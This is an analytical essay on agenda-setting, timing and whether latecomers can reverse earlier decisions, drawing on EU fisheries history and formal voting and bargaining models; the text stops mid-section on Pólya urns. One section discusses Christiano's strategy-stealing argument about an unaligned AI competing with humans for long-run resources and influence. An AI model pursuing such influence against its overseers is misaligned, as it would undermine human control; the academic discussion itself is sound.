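# Agenda-setting, timing, and whether resources gained later can reverse earlier decisions in a fast AI transition

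## What a share of resources buys, and what it may not

Agenda-setting is the choice of which proposals come up for decision, and in what order. Political scientists treat control over that choice as a distinct form of power, because whoever decides what others vote on can shape the result with few votes of their own. The idea also comes up in debates about advanced AI. Some researchers expect a fast AI transition, in which AI systems take over much of the world's economic and scientific work within a few years or less, while governments and companies settle many large questions in a hurry. A group that is weak or absent during the transition might later become as rich and capable as its rivals, but whether it could then undo their decisions is an open question that predates AI.

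### Fishing rights in 1970

On 30 June 1970, Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway met the six members of the European Economic Community in Luxembourg to open talks on joining. Britain's population and economy were roughly the same size as those of France, which was already a member. Later that day, the six members agreed on a Common Fisheries Policy, which let boats from any member state fish in the waters of any other. According to Allers in *Attacking the Sacred Cow*, they did so despite intense lobbying by all four applicants, three of which were among the world's largest fishing nations.

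The timing was deliberate. France had wanted a common policy since the early 1960s, after its fish imports rose from 95,000 tons in 1957 to 242,000 tons in 1962. The Commission, the Community's executive, sent proposals to the member states in 1968, and they argued for two years, largely about who would pay. According to Geary's *Ireland’s EEC Enlargement Negotiations and the Common Fisheries Policy, 1970-1972*, the agriculture commissioner Sicco Mansholt then produced a compromise solely to settle the matter before the entry talks. Applicants had to accept the *acquis communautaire*, the whole body of Community law, including anything the Six adopted before the talks ended. They could ask for transitional measures but not amendments.

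Britain's accession treaty let it keep an exclusive six-mile limit for ten years and impose some restrictions between six and twelve miles during that time, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament. The same answer notes that the 1970 regulation rested partly on a treaty article requiring unanimity. Once Britain joined, it was therefore a veto player, meaning a person or group whose consent is needed to change the status quo. Every other member was one too, so Britain needed their consent to change the rules the Six had written.

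Norway's voters rejected membership of the European Communities in September 1972. Britain joined, then left their successor, the European Union, in 2020. The exit agreement kept full reciprocal access to fishing waters until June 2026, and the two sides have since extended it to 30 June 2038, according to the European Commission's *The EU and UK formalise agreement on full reciprocal access to waters* (2025). Full Fact's *What’s been agreed between the UK and the EU on fishing?* describes the new deal as essentially keeping the status quo on EU access to British waters.

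The case is a flawed test of how much a party loses by arriving late. Britain faced six states acting together and wanted entry to their market, so the two sides had unequal bargaining strength even if Britain and France were equal in size. Denmark accepted the fisheries policy from the start because its fleet stood to gain, so being absent when the rule was made did not by itself make the rule bad for a country. Britain had also passed up a chance to organise with the other applicants. In March 1970 the member of Parliament Jo Grimond asked the government to call a conference with the other three on fish stocks and fishing limits. Hansard (1970) records that the minister refused, partly on the ground that the Community had not yet agreed on a policy, but the Community agreed on one three months later.

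### The strategy-stealing assumption

If equal resources brought equal influence no matter when they were gained, Britain's lateness should have mattered little in the long run. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument close to this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1 per cent. Resources here are money, computing power, labour, territory and other assets with many uses. Christiano reasoned that people could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI, and that each group could seek influence the way the AI does. Each should then do about as well as the AI, which leaves people with about 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

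The reasoning depends on the strategy-stealing assumption that whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so a strategy that forced them to fix their goals first would be of little use to them.

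Money is the easy case because profits can buy almost anything, and if an AI gets rich by founding companies, people with comparable AI could do the same. Copying may lower returns, but equally for everyone. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explains that the second group runs whatever procedure the first group used to find its plan, rather than watching the first group and imitating each move. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in that discussion, suggested calling this "strategy matching".

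Christiano also gives an exception. If groups exercise their influence through a parliament with obscure rules, one group may gain by a procedural manoeuvre that another group of the same size cannot match. He replies that groups can keep the option of setting up a different parliament, and that a majority can stop a minority.

Both replies are persuasive in his own example but much less so when the groups are equal. Ninety-nine per cent can stop 1 per cent, but when two groups hold half each, neither has a majority to stop the other. A group can choose a different parliament, and Norway did something like this in 1972, but it had to forgo membership to do so. A group also has to preserve that option before it needs it. Britain joined, and fifty years later, even after leaving the parliament, it agreed to twelve more years of shared waters.

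Another dispute in the same discussion is directly relevant to timing. Christiano accepted that AI systems that care more about the distant future than people do might gain a one-time advantage, but he thought this left the basic dynamics unchanged. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of the future's potential value. The disagreement depends on whether an early gain fades as others catch up or stays at its original size, and neither offered evidence on that.

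### Taylor's symmetry argument

The mathematics behind Christiano's 99 groups comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players submits one action. The actions and an unknown fact *X* about the world determine how a fixed total of 1 is divided into nonnegative shares. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' names only swaps their shares, so no player has an advantage because of who they are.

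Taylor's main theorem is that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for a whole number *k* above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever *X* turns out to be, if it knows the policy of the players outside it. She proves this by dividing the coalition into *k* − 1 teams, each as big as the opposing group, and letting any leftover players do as they like. Each team draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the opponents use, so by symmetry each team has the same expected share as the opponents. The shares of these *k* groups add up to at most 1, so the opponents' expected share is at most 1/*k*. Christiano's example is the case *k* = 100. When *k* = 2, the players can be split into two equal halves, and the half that copies the other can secure an expected share of one half.

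The guarantee is weaker than it looks between those round fractions. A commenter on the post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

A second theorem supports Christiano's claim that majorities can do better than their share. In one game, every player names a number from 1 to *k*, and those who named the most popular number split the total evenly. A majority coalition picks a number at random, and all its members name it. An outsider matches it with probability 1/*k*, so for large *k* the coalition takes nearly everything.

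However, all the players in this game choose at once. If the outsiders could see the coalition's number before naming their own, they would all name it too, and everyone would get an equal share. Changing only the order of moves would thus eliminate the majority's gain and favour those who move late, though in other games it would favour those who move early. Taylor's theorems cannot be used to determine who would benefit because they do not include the order of moves.

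She raises a related difficulty herself. The best way to gain resources depends on facts about whoever seeks them, such as their location, and it is not obvious how to adapt one group's strategy to another's circumstances. When a group arrives is another such fact. Adopting the fisheries policy before the applicants joined was a good strategy for France in June 1970, but Britain could not copy it in 1973 because it was one of those applicants.

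In the discussion of Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden adds that the total is not fixed in reality. A group can threaten to destroy value, and a small group can leave larger ones to provide things that benefit everyone. Either tactic might give a group more than its proportional share, even without any difference in timing.

### Who steals from whom in Hex

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an older argument about board games that depends on the order of moves. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a symmetric board of hexagonal cells. Each tries to join two opposite sides with an unbroken chain, and stones never move once placed. On a full board, exactly one player has a winning chain, so there are no draws.

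Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, credit John Nash with the proof that the first player can always win at Hex. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could put a stone anywhere, pretend it was not there, and follow that strategy as if moving second. If the strategy ever called for the cell under that stone, the first player would place another stone at random. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since draws are impossible, the first player must have one.

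Both players have equal stones and face the same board, but only one of them can force a win. In the strategy-stealing argument, the first player takes a strategy that would have belonged to the second, so the argument gives no reason to think a latecomer can catch up. Christiano uses the term knowing its origin, but his case that a group can match its rivals has to rest on Taylor's symmetry.

The Hex result has two limits that matter when applying it to politics. It assumes that an extra move never hurts a player, which is false even in chess, where a player sometimes loses because they have to move. It also doesn't identify the winning move. Bodwin and Grossman prove that finding a winning or optimal first move is PSPACE-hard in two broad classes of games where such arguments work, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. An early mover may therefore have a theoretical advantage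 but be unable to find the moves needed to use it.

Hex players also have a remedy, the swap rule, which lets the second player trade places after seeing the first stone. *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016) limits Nash's conclusion to games without this rule. The rule restores the second player's chances without giving anyone more stones, but the players have to agree on it before the game starts.

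### Power over the agenda

The fisheries case involved several kinds of control, and an actor can have one without the others. The Commission drafted the proposals, which gave it agenda-setting power, meaning control over which proposals come up for decision and in what order. The Six also practised gatekeeping, which means preventing a question from being decided at all, when they ruled out amendments by applicants. In October 1970 they went further and reserved any revision of the policy to their foreign ministers, who were also running the entry talks. Geary suggests that those ministers did not trust their agriculture colleagues to hold firm.

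Timing power is control over when a question comes up, including the power to set a deadline or delay. The Six had it because they could finish the policy first and schedule fisheries talks with the applicants for early 1971.

The reversion point is what happens if a proposal fails. Had the Six failed to agree in 1970, each country would have kept its own fishing limits. Once the policy was law, failure to agree on an amendment left equal access in force instead. Leaving the EU changed the reversion point again. Without a new deal, access after June 2026 would have depended on annual negotiations, as the Institute for Government explains. That fallback improved Britain's position, but Britain chose to give it up for gains in other areas, as part of a wider package that included a defence partnership and possible deals on food standards and emissions trading.

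Power of this sort is hard to see from outside. In *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl measured influence by counting how often a person got an important policy started or vetoed one that others had started. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that this misses the power of people who sustain the values and procedures that keep certain issues out of public decision. Such people may never appear in a recorded dispute, and when they are most successful, there is no specific decision to point to.

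One of their examples is a New Haven citizens' commission that never initiated a proposal or vetoed one from the mayor, Richard Lee. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might just as plausibly have been so powerful that Lee proposed only what it would accept. They developed the idea in a second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions*.

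Their argument implies that resources alone may not be enough, since a latecomer can pay for lawyers, campaigns and votes and still lose if its question never comes up. But the New Haven example also gives some support to the view that resources can be enough. If Bachrach and Baratz read the commission correctly, the man who formally set the agenda was limiting it to suit people who had no formal role in setting it. Agenda-setters who expect trouble from a rich newcomer may likewise give it what it wants before it asks.

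Dahl replied that nobody can confirm arguments of this kind without examining concrete decisions. He had a point, since an issue may be missing from the agenda because of gatekeeping or because nobody cares about it. The fisheries case avoids this problem only because the Six wrote down their gatekeeping.

### Equal resources, unequal timing

A fair test compares two groups, A and B, that now have equal resources. A took part when a rule was made. B is a latecomer, a group that drew level only afterwards. For a rule that can be measured on a scale, such as the width of an exclusive fishing zone, let *x*₀ be the rule A made without B, *x*\* the rule that A and B would have made together as equals, and *x*ₜ the rule in force *t* years after B caught up. If *x*₀ and *x*\* differ, the part of the early gap that survives is

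(*x*ₜ − *x*\*) / (*x*₀ − *x*\*).

The fraction is 1 if nothing has changed since A's decision and 0 if B has undone it. If equal resources bring equal influence regardless of when a group acquired them, the fraction should fall towards 0 over time.

A low fraction does not show that lateness did B no harm, because B may have given up a lot to achieve it. The cost of reversal is whatever a latecomer must spend or give up to undo an earlier decision, if it can do so at all. If two groups start with equal resources and only one has to spend some on a reversal, that group ends up with less.

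A high fraction also needs careful interpretation, because B may have come to like the rule or have built fleets and businesses around it. Social scientists call an outcome path dependent when it is still shaped by early events that could easily have gone otherwise. Lock-in is the stronger claim that, after some event, far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. A rule can last for decades because nobody with the power to change it wants to, and in that case its survival is not evidence that a latecomer would fail if it tried to change the rule.

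*x*\* is hard to measure, because nobody knows what fisheries policy ten countries would have written together in 1970. A laboratory experiment can get closer to measuring it by randomly choosing which of two otherwise equal players moves first, though the stakes are far lower than in a treaty. Historians have to find cases that differ in timing and in little else. The strongest evidence against the latecomer's chances would be a group that reached equality with its rivals, wanted the rule changed, and had to give up more to change it than those rivals had given up to make it.

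## Models of agenda control among equal voters

Participants in a formal model can be exactly equal, unlike those in any historical case. In the models that follow, every voter has one vote and nobody is richer or stronger than anyone else, but one participant, the agenda setter (or setter for short), decides what the others vote on. Whatever the setter gains therefore comes from the right to propose.

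### One proposal and one vote

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) consider local referendums on public spending. A setter, such as a school superintendent or a highway department, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, the reversion point applies, which is a fallback budget fixed by law that the setter cannot change.

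Suppose the possible budgets lie on a line from 0 to 100, and each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their favourite. The median voter, who has as many voters above as below, is at 50. The setter is at 100 and the reversion point is 20. The median voter will accept any budget from 20 to 80, since 20 and 80 are both 30 points from 50. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) Everyone whose favourite is above 50 is closer to 80 than to 20, so they also vote for 80. This makes 80 the highest budget the setter can get passed.

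If anyone could make a counterproposal, somebody would offer 50, which beats every other point in a majority vote. The setter's monopoly on proposals therefore moves the outcome 30 points in her favor, although she has no more votes than anyone else.

For a median voter at *m*, a setter at *s* and a reversion point *q* below *m*, the budget that passes is the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*. If *m* is 50 and *s* is 100, the setter gets her favourite budget, 100, when the reversion point is 0. When the reversion point is 50, the budget stays at 50 because a majority would reject any increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the reversion point is below the median voter's favourite, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve.

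This has some odd consequences. If the law let the setter impose a budget of 45 without asking anyone, voters would approve at most 55, so most of them would be better off than when she needed their consent for everything above 20. In another of the paper's examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one, even though under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the size worth building would not depend on the old bridge's condition. In the mid-1970s, Congress was considering bills to cut waste by reviewing federal programmes from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could raise spending on programmes that a majority did not want to lose, if the agencies still wrote the proposals.

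The same logic can work against whoever moved first. Suppose 80 is now the law, and the right to propose passes to someone at 0. The median voter, at 50, is 30 points from the status quo and will accept anything down to 20, so the new setter proposes 20 and wins. If the two setters would have agreed on 50 as equals, the fraction of the early gap that survives is (20 − 50)/(80 − 50), or −1, which means the new setter has undone the first setter's gain and made an equal gain in the other direction. This was possible because the first setter moved the law so far from the median. If the first setter had stopped at 60, the new setter could have got no further than 40.

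A latecomer that gains voters but not the right to propose does much worse. Suppose it wins over enough people to move the median voter's preferred budget from 50 to 30. A majority would now prefer a budget much lower than 80, but the setter, who prefers 100, would not, so she proposes nothing and the budget stays at 80. In this model, reversal depends on whether the latecomer can use its resources to gain the right to propose. Romer and Rosenthal thought that groups wanting lower budgets would have good reason to spend on weakening the setter's monopoly, though organising them might be very costly. They left open whether competition for the setter's position would bring the outcome back to the median.

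Their model covers a single vote in which everyone turns out and the setter knows exactly what voters want. They proposed to test it on school budgets in Oregon, where the reversion point depended on what a district had spent in 1916. The model also takes the reversion point as given, whereas the Six changed theirs in 1970.

### Majorities that go in circles

When policies lie on a line, the median voter's favourite beats every other policy in a majority vote, which limits what a setter can do. When a decision covers two or more issues, there is almost never a policy that beats all others, and majority preferences can form a cycle. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three voters and a setter rank four policies as follows.

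| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The setter has no vote, and the status quo is *z*, her least favourite policy. Voters 2 and 3 prefer *y* to *z*, voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, and voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*. If voters compare each proposal only with the policy in force, the setter can propose *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and win each vote by two to one. She ends up with *w*, her favourite, although all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

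McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that such paths almost always exist when policies are points in a space of two or more dimensions and each voter prefers points closer to their own ideal. Unless some point is unbeaten, which is very unlikely, a chain of majority votes connects any point to any other, so a setter who controls the sequence can reach any outcome. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to nearly any continuous preferences, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative, such as *w* here.

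The theorem needs strong assumptions. The setter must know every voter's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as she likes. Voters must support any proposal they find even slightly better than the policy in force, without considering what the setter will propose next.

### Voters who look ahead

Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast dropped the last assumption in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), a paper that led to a better-known article in 1984. They found a limit on the setter's power when she announces her whole list of proposals before voting starts and voters reason backwards from the final vote.

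Suppose the setter announces the same list as before: *y*, *x*, *w*. In the final vote, *w* would beat *x* but lose to *y* or *z*. Voters therefore know at the second vote that passing *x* means getting *w*. If *y* is in force by then, voters 2 and 3 reject *x* because they prefer *y* to *w*. The first vote therefore decides between *y* and *z*, *y* wins, and the setter gets her third choice.

She does better by listing *x* first and *y* second. If *x* passes, it will beat *y* in the final vote, and if *x* fails, *y* will beat *z*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *x* to *y*, so they pass *x*, even though a majority would rather keep *z* than move to *x*.

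She cannot get *w* with any fixed list of this kind. Shepsle and Weingast proved that she cannot reach any policy that the status quo covers. One policy covers another if a majority prefers the first to the second, and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*.

The limit also depends on the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) points out that real agendas, notably in Congress, often take other forms, and that the setter regains influence in models that allow for them. For example, under some rules the first proposal to pass ends the debate. Suppose the setter lists *w*, *x* and *y* in that order. Voters know that *y* would beat *z* in the final vote, so they would pass *x* in the second vote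 to avoid *y*, and they pass *w* in the first vote to avoid *x*. The setter gets her first choice instead of her second because the rule for ending debate has changed, even though the voters are as far-sighted as before.

### Proposals made in real time

Many setters never have to publish a list of proposals before voting begins, so Ali and colleagues model a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The number of rounds is known, and the policy in force after the last round takes effect. The setter gains flexibility but can no longer bind herself to a plan, and it is not obvious in advance which matters more.

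With three rounds and a status quo of *z*, the reasoning starts from the end:

- **Last round.** The setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that a majority prefers to the one in force. From *z* she gets *y*, from *y* she gets *x*, and from *x* she gets *w*.
- **Second round.** If *z* is in force, she proposes *y*. Passing it will lead to *x* in the last round, and rejecting it will lead to *y*. Voters 1 and 2 prefer *x*, so the proposal passes and the final result is *x*. If *y* is in force instead, she proposes *x*. Passing it will lead to *w*, and rejecting it will lead to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*, so the final result is *w*.
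- **First round.** With *z* in force, she proposes *y*. Passing it will lead to *w*, and rejecting it will lead to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w*, so they pass it.

The setter gets *w* through the same steps as with short-sighted voters, although these voters foresee every step. Voter 1 begins by voting for *y*, the policy voter 1 likes least, because approving it leads to *w*, which voter 1 prefers to *x*, the result of rejecting it.

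All three voters would gain by agreeing to reject every proposal and keep *z*. But the agreement would collapse in the last round, when voters 2 and 3 could get *y* by breaking it. Voter 1 can foresee this, so the agreement offers no protection in earlier rounds either. A bloc that could bind its members would hold, and Ali and colleagues leave open how far such blocs would weaken a setter in general. This suggests that a latecomer might gain more by spending money on holding an alliance together than on winning individual votes.

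The general result depends on a condition called manipulability. A set of policies and preferences is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. When this condition holds and there are enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, whatever the initial status quo. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's ranking, one round fewer than the number of policies is always enough. When the condition fails, the setter cannot get her favourite policy from some starting points.

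Manipulability fails when policies lie on a line. Between the median voter at 50 and the setter at 100, any move towards one is a move away from the other, so a setter who has reached 80 can gain nothing from further rounds. In two dimensions, it fails whenever the setter's favourite lies outside the area that the voters' favourites span. In three or more, it almost always holds if people prefer closer points. The proof uses the fact that small sideways moves from the current policy leave the setter almost as well off. With three dimensions, these moves form a plane, and some small move along that plane will please a majority. The setter can then tilt that move slightly towards her own favourite, so that both she and the majority gain.

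A setter facing a decision on one or two issues can therefore gain by attaching other issues to it. She can gain even by attaching an issue already settled in her favour, because reopening it makes new trades possible.

### Why side payments help the setter

Adding money makes any problem manipulable, as long as no voter has a veto. Suppose a setter and three voters are dividing 90 dollars, and the status quo gives each voter 30 and the setter nothing. In a single vote, the setter can take one voter's 30 dollars and win over the other two with a token payment. If she gets a second round, the voter who now has nothing will support her for a small payment. She then needs only one of the other two, and can take the remaining voter's 30. By the third round, two voters have almost nothing to lose, so they help her take the last 30.

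Looking ahead does not protect the voters. If they rejected the first proposal, the setter would still have two rounds left and would use them to leave two of the three voters with nothing. Those two therefore lose nothing by accepting the first proposal.

Ali and colleagues prove that three rounds are enough for any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority, however many voters there are. Stricter rules take longer, with a bound of ten rounds if nine out of ten voters must agree. By the end, the setter has to pay little or nothing. The ability to move money helps her because she can always rebuild her majority at the expense of whoever still has something to lose.

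These theorems apply to bodies that decide by majority and let one person or committee write the proposals. A veto changes the result, because the setter cannot take anything from a voter whose consent she needs, so the theorems do not cover the fisheries case.

In theory, if the condition holds and there are enough rounds, the setter in such bodies gets her favourite policy from any starting point. Earlier decisions therefore place no lasting limit on a new setter, and a latecomer that captured the right to propose could undo all of them. The only early decision that would still matter is the choice of who sets the agenda.

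### Deadlines and reconsideration

The setter's power in the three-round example depends on having a last round. When she proposes *x* in the last round, voters can rely on getting *x* because she has no time left to replace it with *w*. Without a last round, she cannot give them that assurance.

Anesi and Seidmann (2014), in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*, study bargaining that stops only when nobody is able or willing to change the policy in force. Ali and colleagues apply that rule to their four policies:

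1. If *w* is in force, the setter leaves it there.
2. If *x* is in force, she proposes *w* and wins.
3. If *y* is in force, voters know that accepting *x* would soon bring *w*. Most of them prefer *y* to *w*, so they reject both, and *y* stays.
4. If *z* is in force, she proposes *y*, which passes and then stays.

Starting from *z*, the setter gets *y* with one round, *x* with two and *w* with three, but only *y* if the number of rounds is unlimited. For finite sets of policies without ties, Ali and colleagues prove that extra rounds never hurt her as long as their number is fixed, and that unlimited rounds never leave her better off than a single round.

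*Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010) shows how voters protect themselves when a setter can keep making new proposals. Three players divide ten dollars in whole dollars, starting from a status quo of 3, 3 and 4. The first player is the setter, who in this model also votes. If there is only one vote, the setter proposes 7, 3 and 0, and the proposal passes because the second player loses nothing and agrees.

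The outcome changes if the setter has a high probability of being able to reopen the question after each vote. If the second player accepted a split of 7, 3 and 0 dollars, the setter could next propose 10, 0 and 0 with the support of the third player, who would have nothing left to lose. Out of self-interest, the second player therefore refuses any proposal that leaves the third with less than 3 dollars, and the third protects the second in the same way. The outcome is 4, 3 and 3, which reduces the setter's gain from 4 dollars to 1.

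Diermeier and Fong prove that, in the equilibria they study, the power to reconsider never benefits the setter, whatever the voters' preferences. She would like to promise not to reopen a decision, but nobody would believe her. The result requires a finite set of policies, which they defend by pointing out that real budgets have a smallest unit. They also note that there are other equilibria in which a setter who randomises her proposals eventually gets everything. Unlimited reconsideration therefore allows voters to resist the setter but does not guarantee that they will.

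The same mechanism can block a latecomer that has gained the right to propose. In another of Diermeier and Fong's examples, the status quo is a compromise between players 2 and 3, and it is the worst policy for the setter, player 1. She proposes a compromise with player 2 that player 2 likes as much as the status quo. Player 2 would accept if there were only one vote. When the decision can be reconsidered, player 2 refuses, because player 3, now left out, would help the setter pass the setter's favourite policy, which is worse for player 2. The old compromise therefore stays in place even though the setter controls every proposal. This example of path dependence among equal voters shows that controlling the agenda is not always enough to reverse an early decision.

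Which model fits depends on the decision. Ali and colleagues argue that many negotiations, such as those over next year's budget, concern a particular date and must end before it. Diermeier and Fong consider programmes such as Social Security, which continue until someone changes them. Anesi and Seidmann report that the European Union's Council of Ministers reaches more than 80 per cent of its decisions without a formal final vote, and they model such talks as ending when discussion runs out. They also find that gaining the right to propose can leave a participant worse off, because the extra proposer changes which policies the others can safely accept.

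A setter who gains so much from a deadline has reason to create one. Ali and colleagues suggest that she might manufacture a crisis or tie her proposal to something with a fixed date, such as raising the government's debt ceiling. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start. When side payments are possible and a simple majority decides, she can get everything with three rounds' notice.

Deadlines also affect who gains when the right to propose passes from one person to another. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in which any policy can be replaced until a fixed end, and the last proposer is effectively a dictator. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2014), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, study bargaining that ends once a proposal passes. They find that the first proposer takes the whole surplus if legislators can rule out enough of the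 next round's possible proposers in advance. Whether early or late proposers have the advantage can thus depend on whether a passed proposal is final.

### Limits on how far a setter can move a group

McKelvey's theorem guarantees a path to any policy but does not specify its length. In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) worked out how far each vote can move policy when voters prefer policies closer to their own ideal points.

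Each voter's favourite policy is a point on a plane. A median line has no more than half of these points on either side. If all the median lines cross at one point, that point is unbeaten, but usually they do not. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is a kind of middle of the electorate, and its radius *r* measures how far the group is from having an unbeaten policy.

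A setter can move policy from any status quo to any point closer to the centre of the yolk in at most two votes, whether or not voters look ahead. Moving policy outward is harder, because a proposal always loses if it is more than 2*r* farther from the centre than the policy in force. A series of *k* votes can therefore move policy outward by at most 2*kr*. If voters look ahead and the setter has to announce her list of proposals in advance, the total is at most 4*r*, however long the list is.

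Ordinary parliamentary rules can be stricter still. British and American procedure normally puts the status quo in the last vote, so a proposal must beat it directly to win. This limits the total outward move to 2*r*, and the setter can do no better than make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

Even these limits overstate the setter's power. To gain close to 2*r* in one vote, she has to jump across to the far side of the yolk, so a long outward path requires ever wider swings back and forth. Many voting bodies would not tolerate that. If each proposal can differ from the policy in force by at most *s*, and that limit binds, the farthest she can get in one vote from a distance *d* is √(*d*² + 2*rs*). For *r* = 1 and *s* = 6, Feld and colleagues report that the setter can reach only about 10.6 from a distance of 10, and only about 30.2 from 30. Without the limit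 on step size, she might have gained nearly 2 each time.

These bounds also apply to the real-time model and make its result less alarming. With far-sighted voters and a finite set of policies, the final outcome is the end of a chain in which each policy beats the one before, so each round can move policy at most 2*r* farther from the yolk's centre. If the yolk has a radius of 1, the status quo is at its centre, and the setter's favourite policy is 60 units away, she needs at least 30 rounds to reach it. Six rounds would take her no farther than 12 units. Ali and colleagues are right that she eventually gets her way even when voters nearly agree with one another, but near agreement makes the yolk small, so she needs many rounds. This limit does not apply to side payments, because people who are dividing money do not judge an offer by its distance from a favourite point.

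The protection this gives depends on the size of the group. With three voters at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle and each voter is 2*r* from its centre, so agenda control can be strong. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion in larger groups. They also note that Shepsle and Weingast thought their own limit was fairly loose, but relied on examples with three voters.

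For a latecomer that can get its proposals onto the agenda, the geometry makes an extreme early decision easier to reverse than a moderate one. If the first group pushed policy far from the centre, the latecomer can bring it back in two votes. If the first group chose a policy near the centre, the latecomer faces the same limits on moving policy outward as any other agenda setter.

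## Models of moving first and of what reversal costs

An agenda-setter gains by controlling what other people vote on, but a group can also gain by moving early where nobody votes. Economists and political scientists have modelled several ways this can happen. The resources a latecomer would need to undo the early move vary greatly between them.

### Commitment

In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm sets its output before another. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. A firm whose rival produces *q* earns most by producing half of 120 − *q*. Therefore, if both choose at the same time, each produces 40, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600.

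Now suppose one firm can commit first. It knows that its rival will produce half of whatever market remains, so it commits to 60 and the rival produces 30. The price falls to 30, and the first firm earns 1,800 while the rival earns 900. They have the same technology and customers, so the whole difference in earnings comes from the order in which they moved.

The second firm could retaliate by also producing 60, which would push the price to zero and leave both firms with nothing. If the second firm could have committed to this in advance, the first firm would have produced less. But once the first firm's 60 is fixed, retaliating would cost the second firm its profit of 900, so the threat is not credible.

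The advantage lasts only if the first firm cannot withdraw its commitment. If its rival produces 30, the first firm would earn 2,025 by cutting its own output to 45. A rival that expects this cut has no reason to stay at 30. If the firms take turns adjusting, starting with the first firm, their outputs are 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25 and so on, approaching 40 each. The first firm's excess over 40 shrinks from 20 to 5 to 1.25, falling to a quarter of its previous size each round.

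Even a binding commitment can favour whoever moves second. Suppose the two products are similar but not identical, and the firms choose prices instead of quantities. Each firm's sales equal 120 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they choose at the same time, both charge 40 and earn 3,200. If one commits first, it charges about 42.9 and the other undercuts it at about 40.7. The first then earns about 3,214 and the second about 3,315. The first firm's high price encourages its rival to raise its own price too, and the rival gets more of the benefit. When firms choose quantities, by contrast, a large output by one makes the other produce less. An early claim on a scarce resource, such as fishing grounds, is more like choosing quantities.

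Thomas Schelling applied the idea of commitment to bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale has to accept it. The seller could have gained the same kind of advantage by committing first.

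In politics, people often bind themselves and their opponents with the same rule. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, notes that those who design institutions expect their rivals to hold office one day, so they may write rules that nobody can easily change. His examples are the European Union's unanimity requirements and the supermajorities needed to amend the American constitution. If such a rule turns out badly, its designers will also struggle to change it. They can protect themselves by including a way to reverse it, but a latecomer may be able to use that too.

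### Leads that feed on themselves

Some early moves need no commitment because they make further moves in the same direction more attractive. Economists say a choice has increasing returns when it becomes more rewarding the more often people make it. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds two balls of different colours. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of each colour swings widely at first and then settles, but it can settle at any value. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Pólya's Urn* gives the distribution of the final share. With these two starting balls, every share is equally likely.

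The expected share of red balls after the next draw always equals the current share. With one ball of each colour, it is 1/2. If someone adds a red ball before the first draw, the urn holds two red and one blue. The next draw then brings the red share to 3/4 with probability 2/3 or to 2/4 with probability 1/3, which averages to 2/3. That average stays the same through every later draw, so the extra ball raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance that red ends up with a majority also rises, from 1/2 to 3/4.

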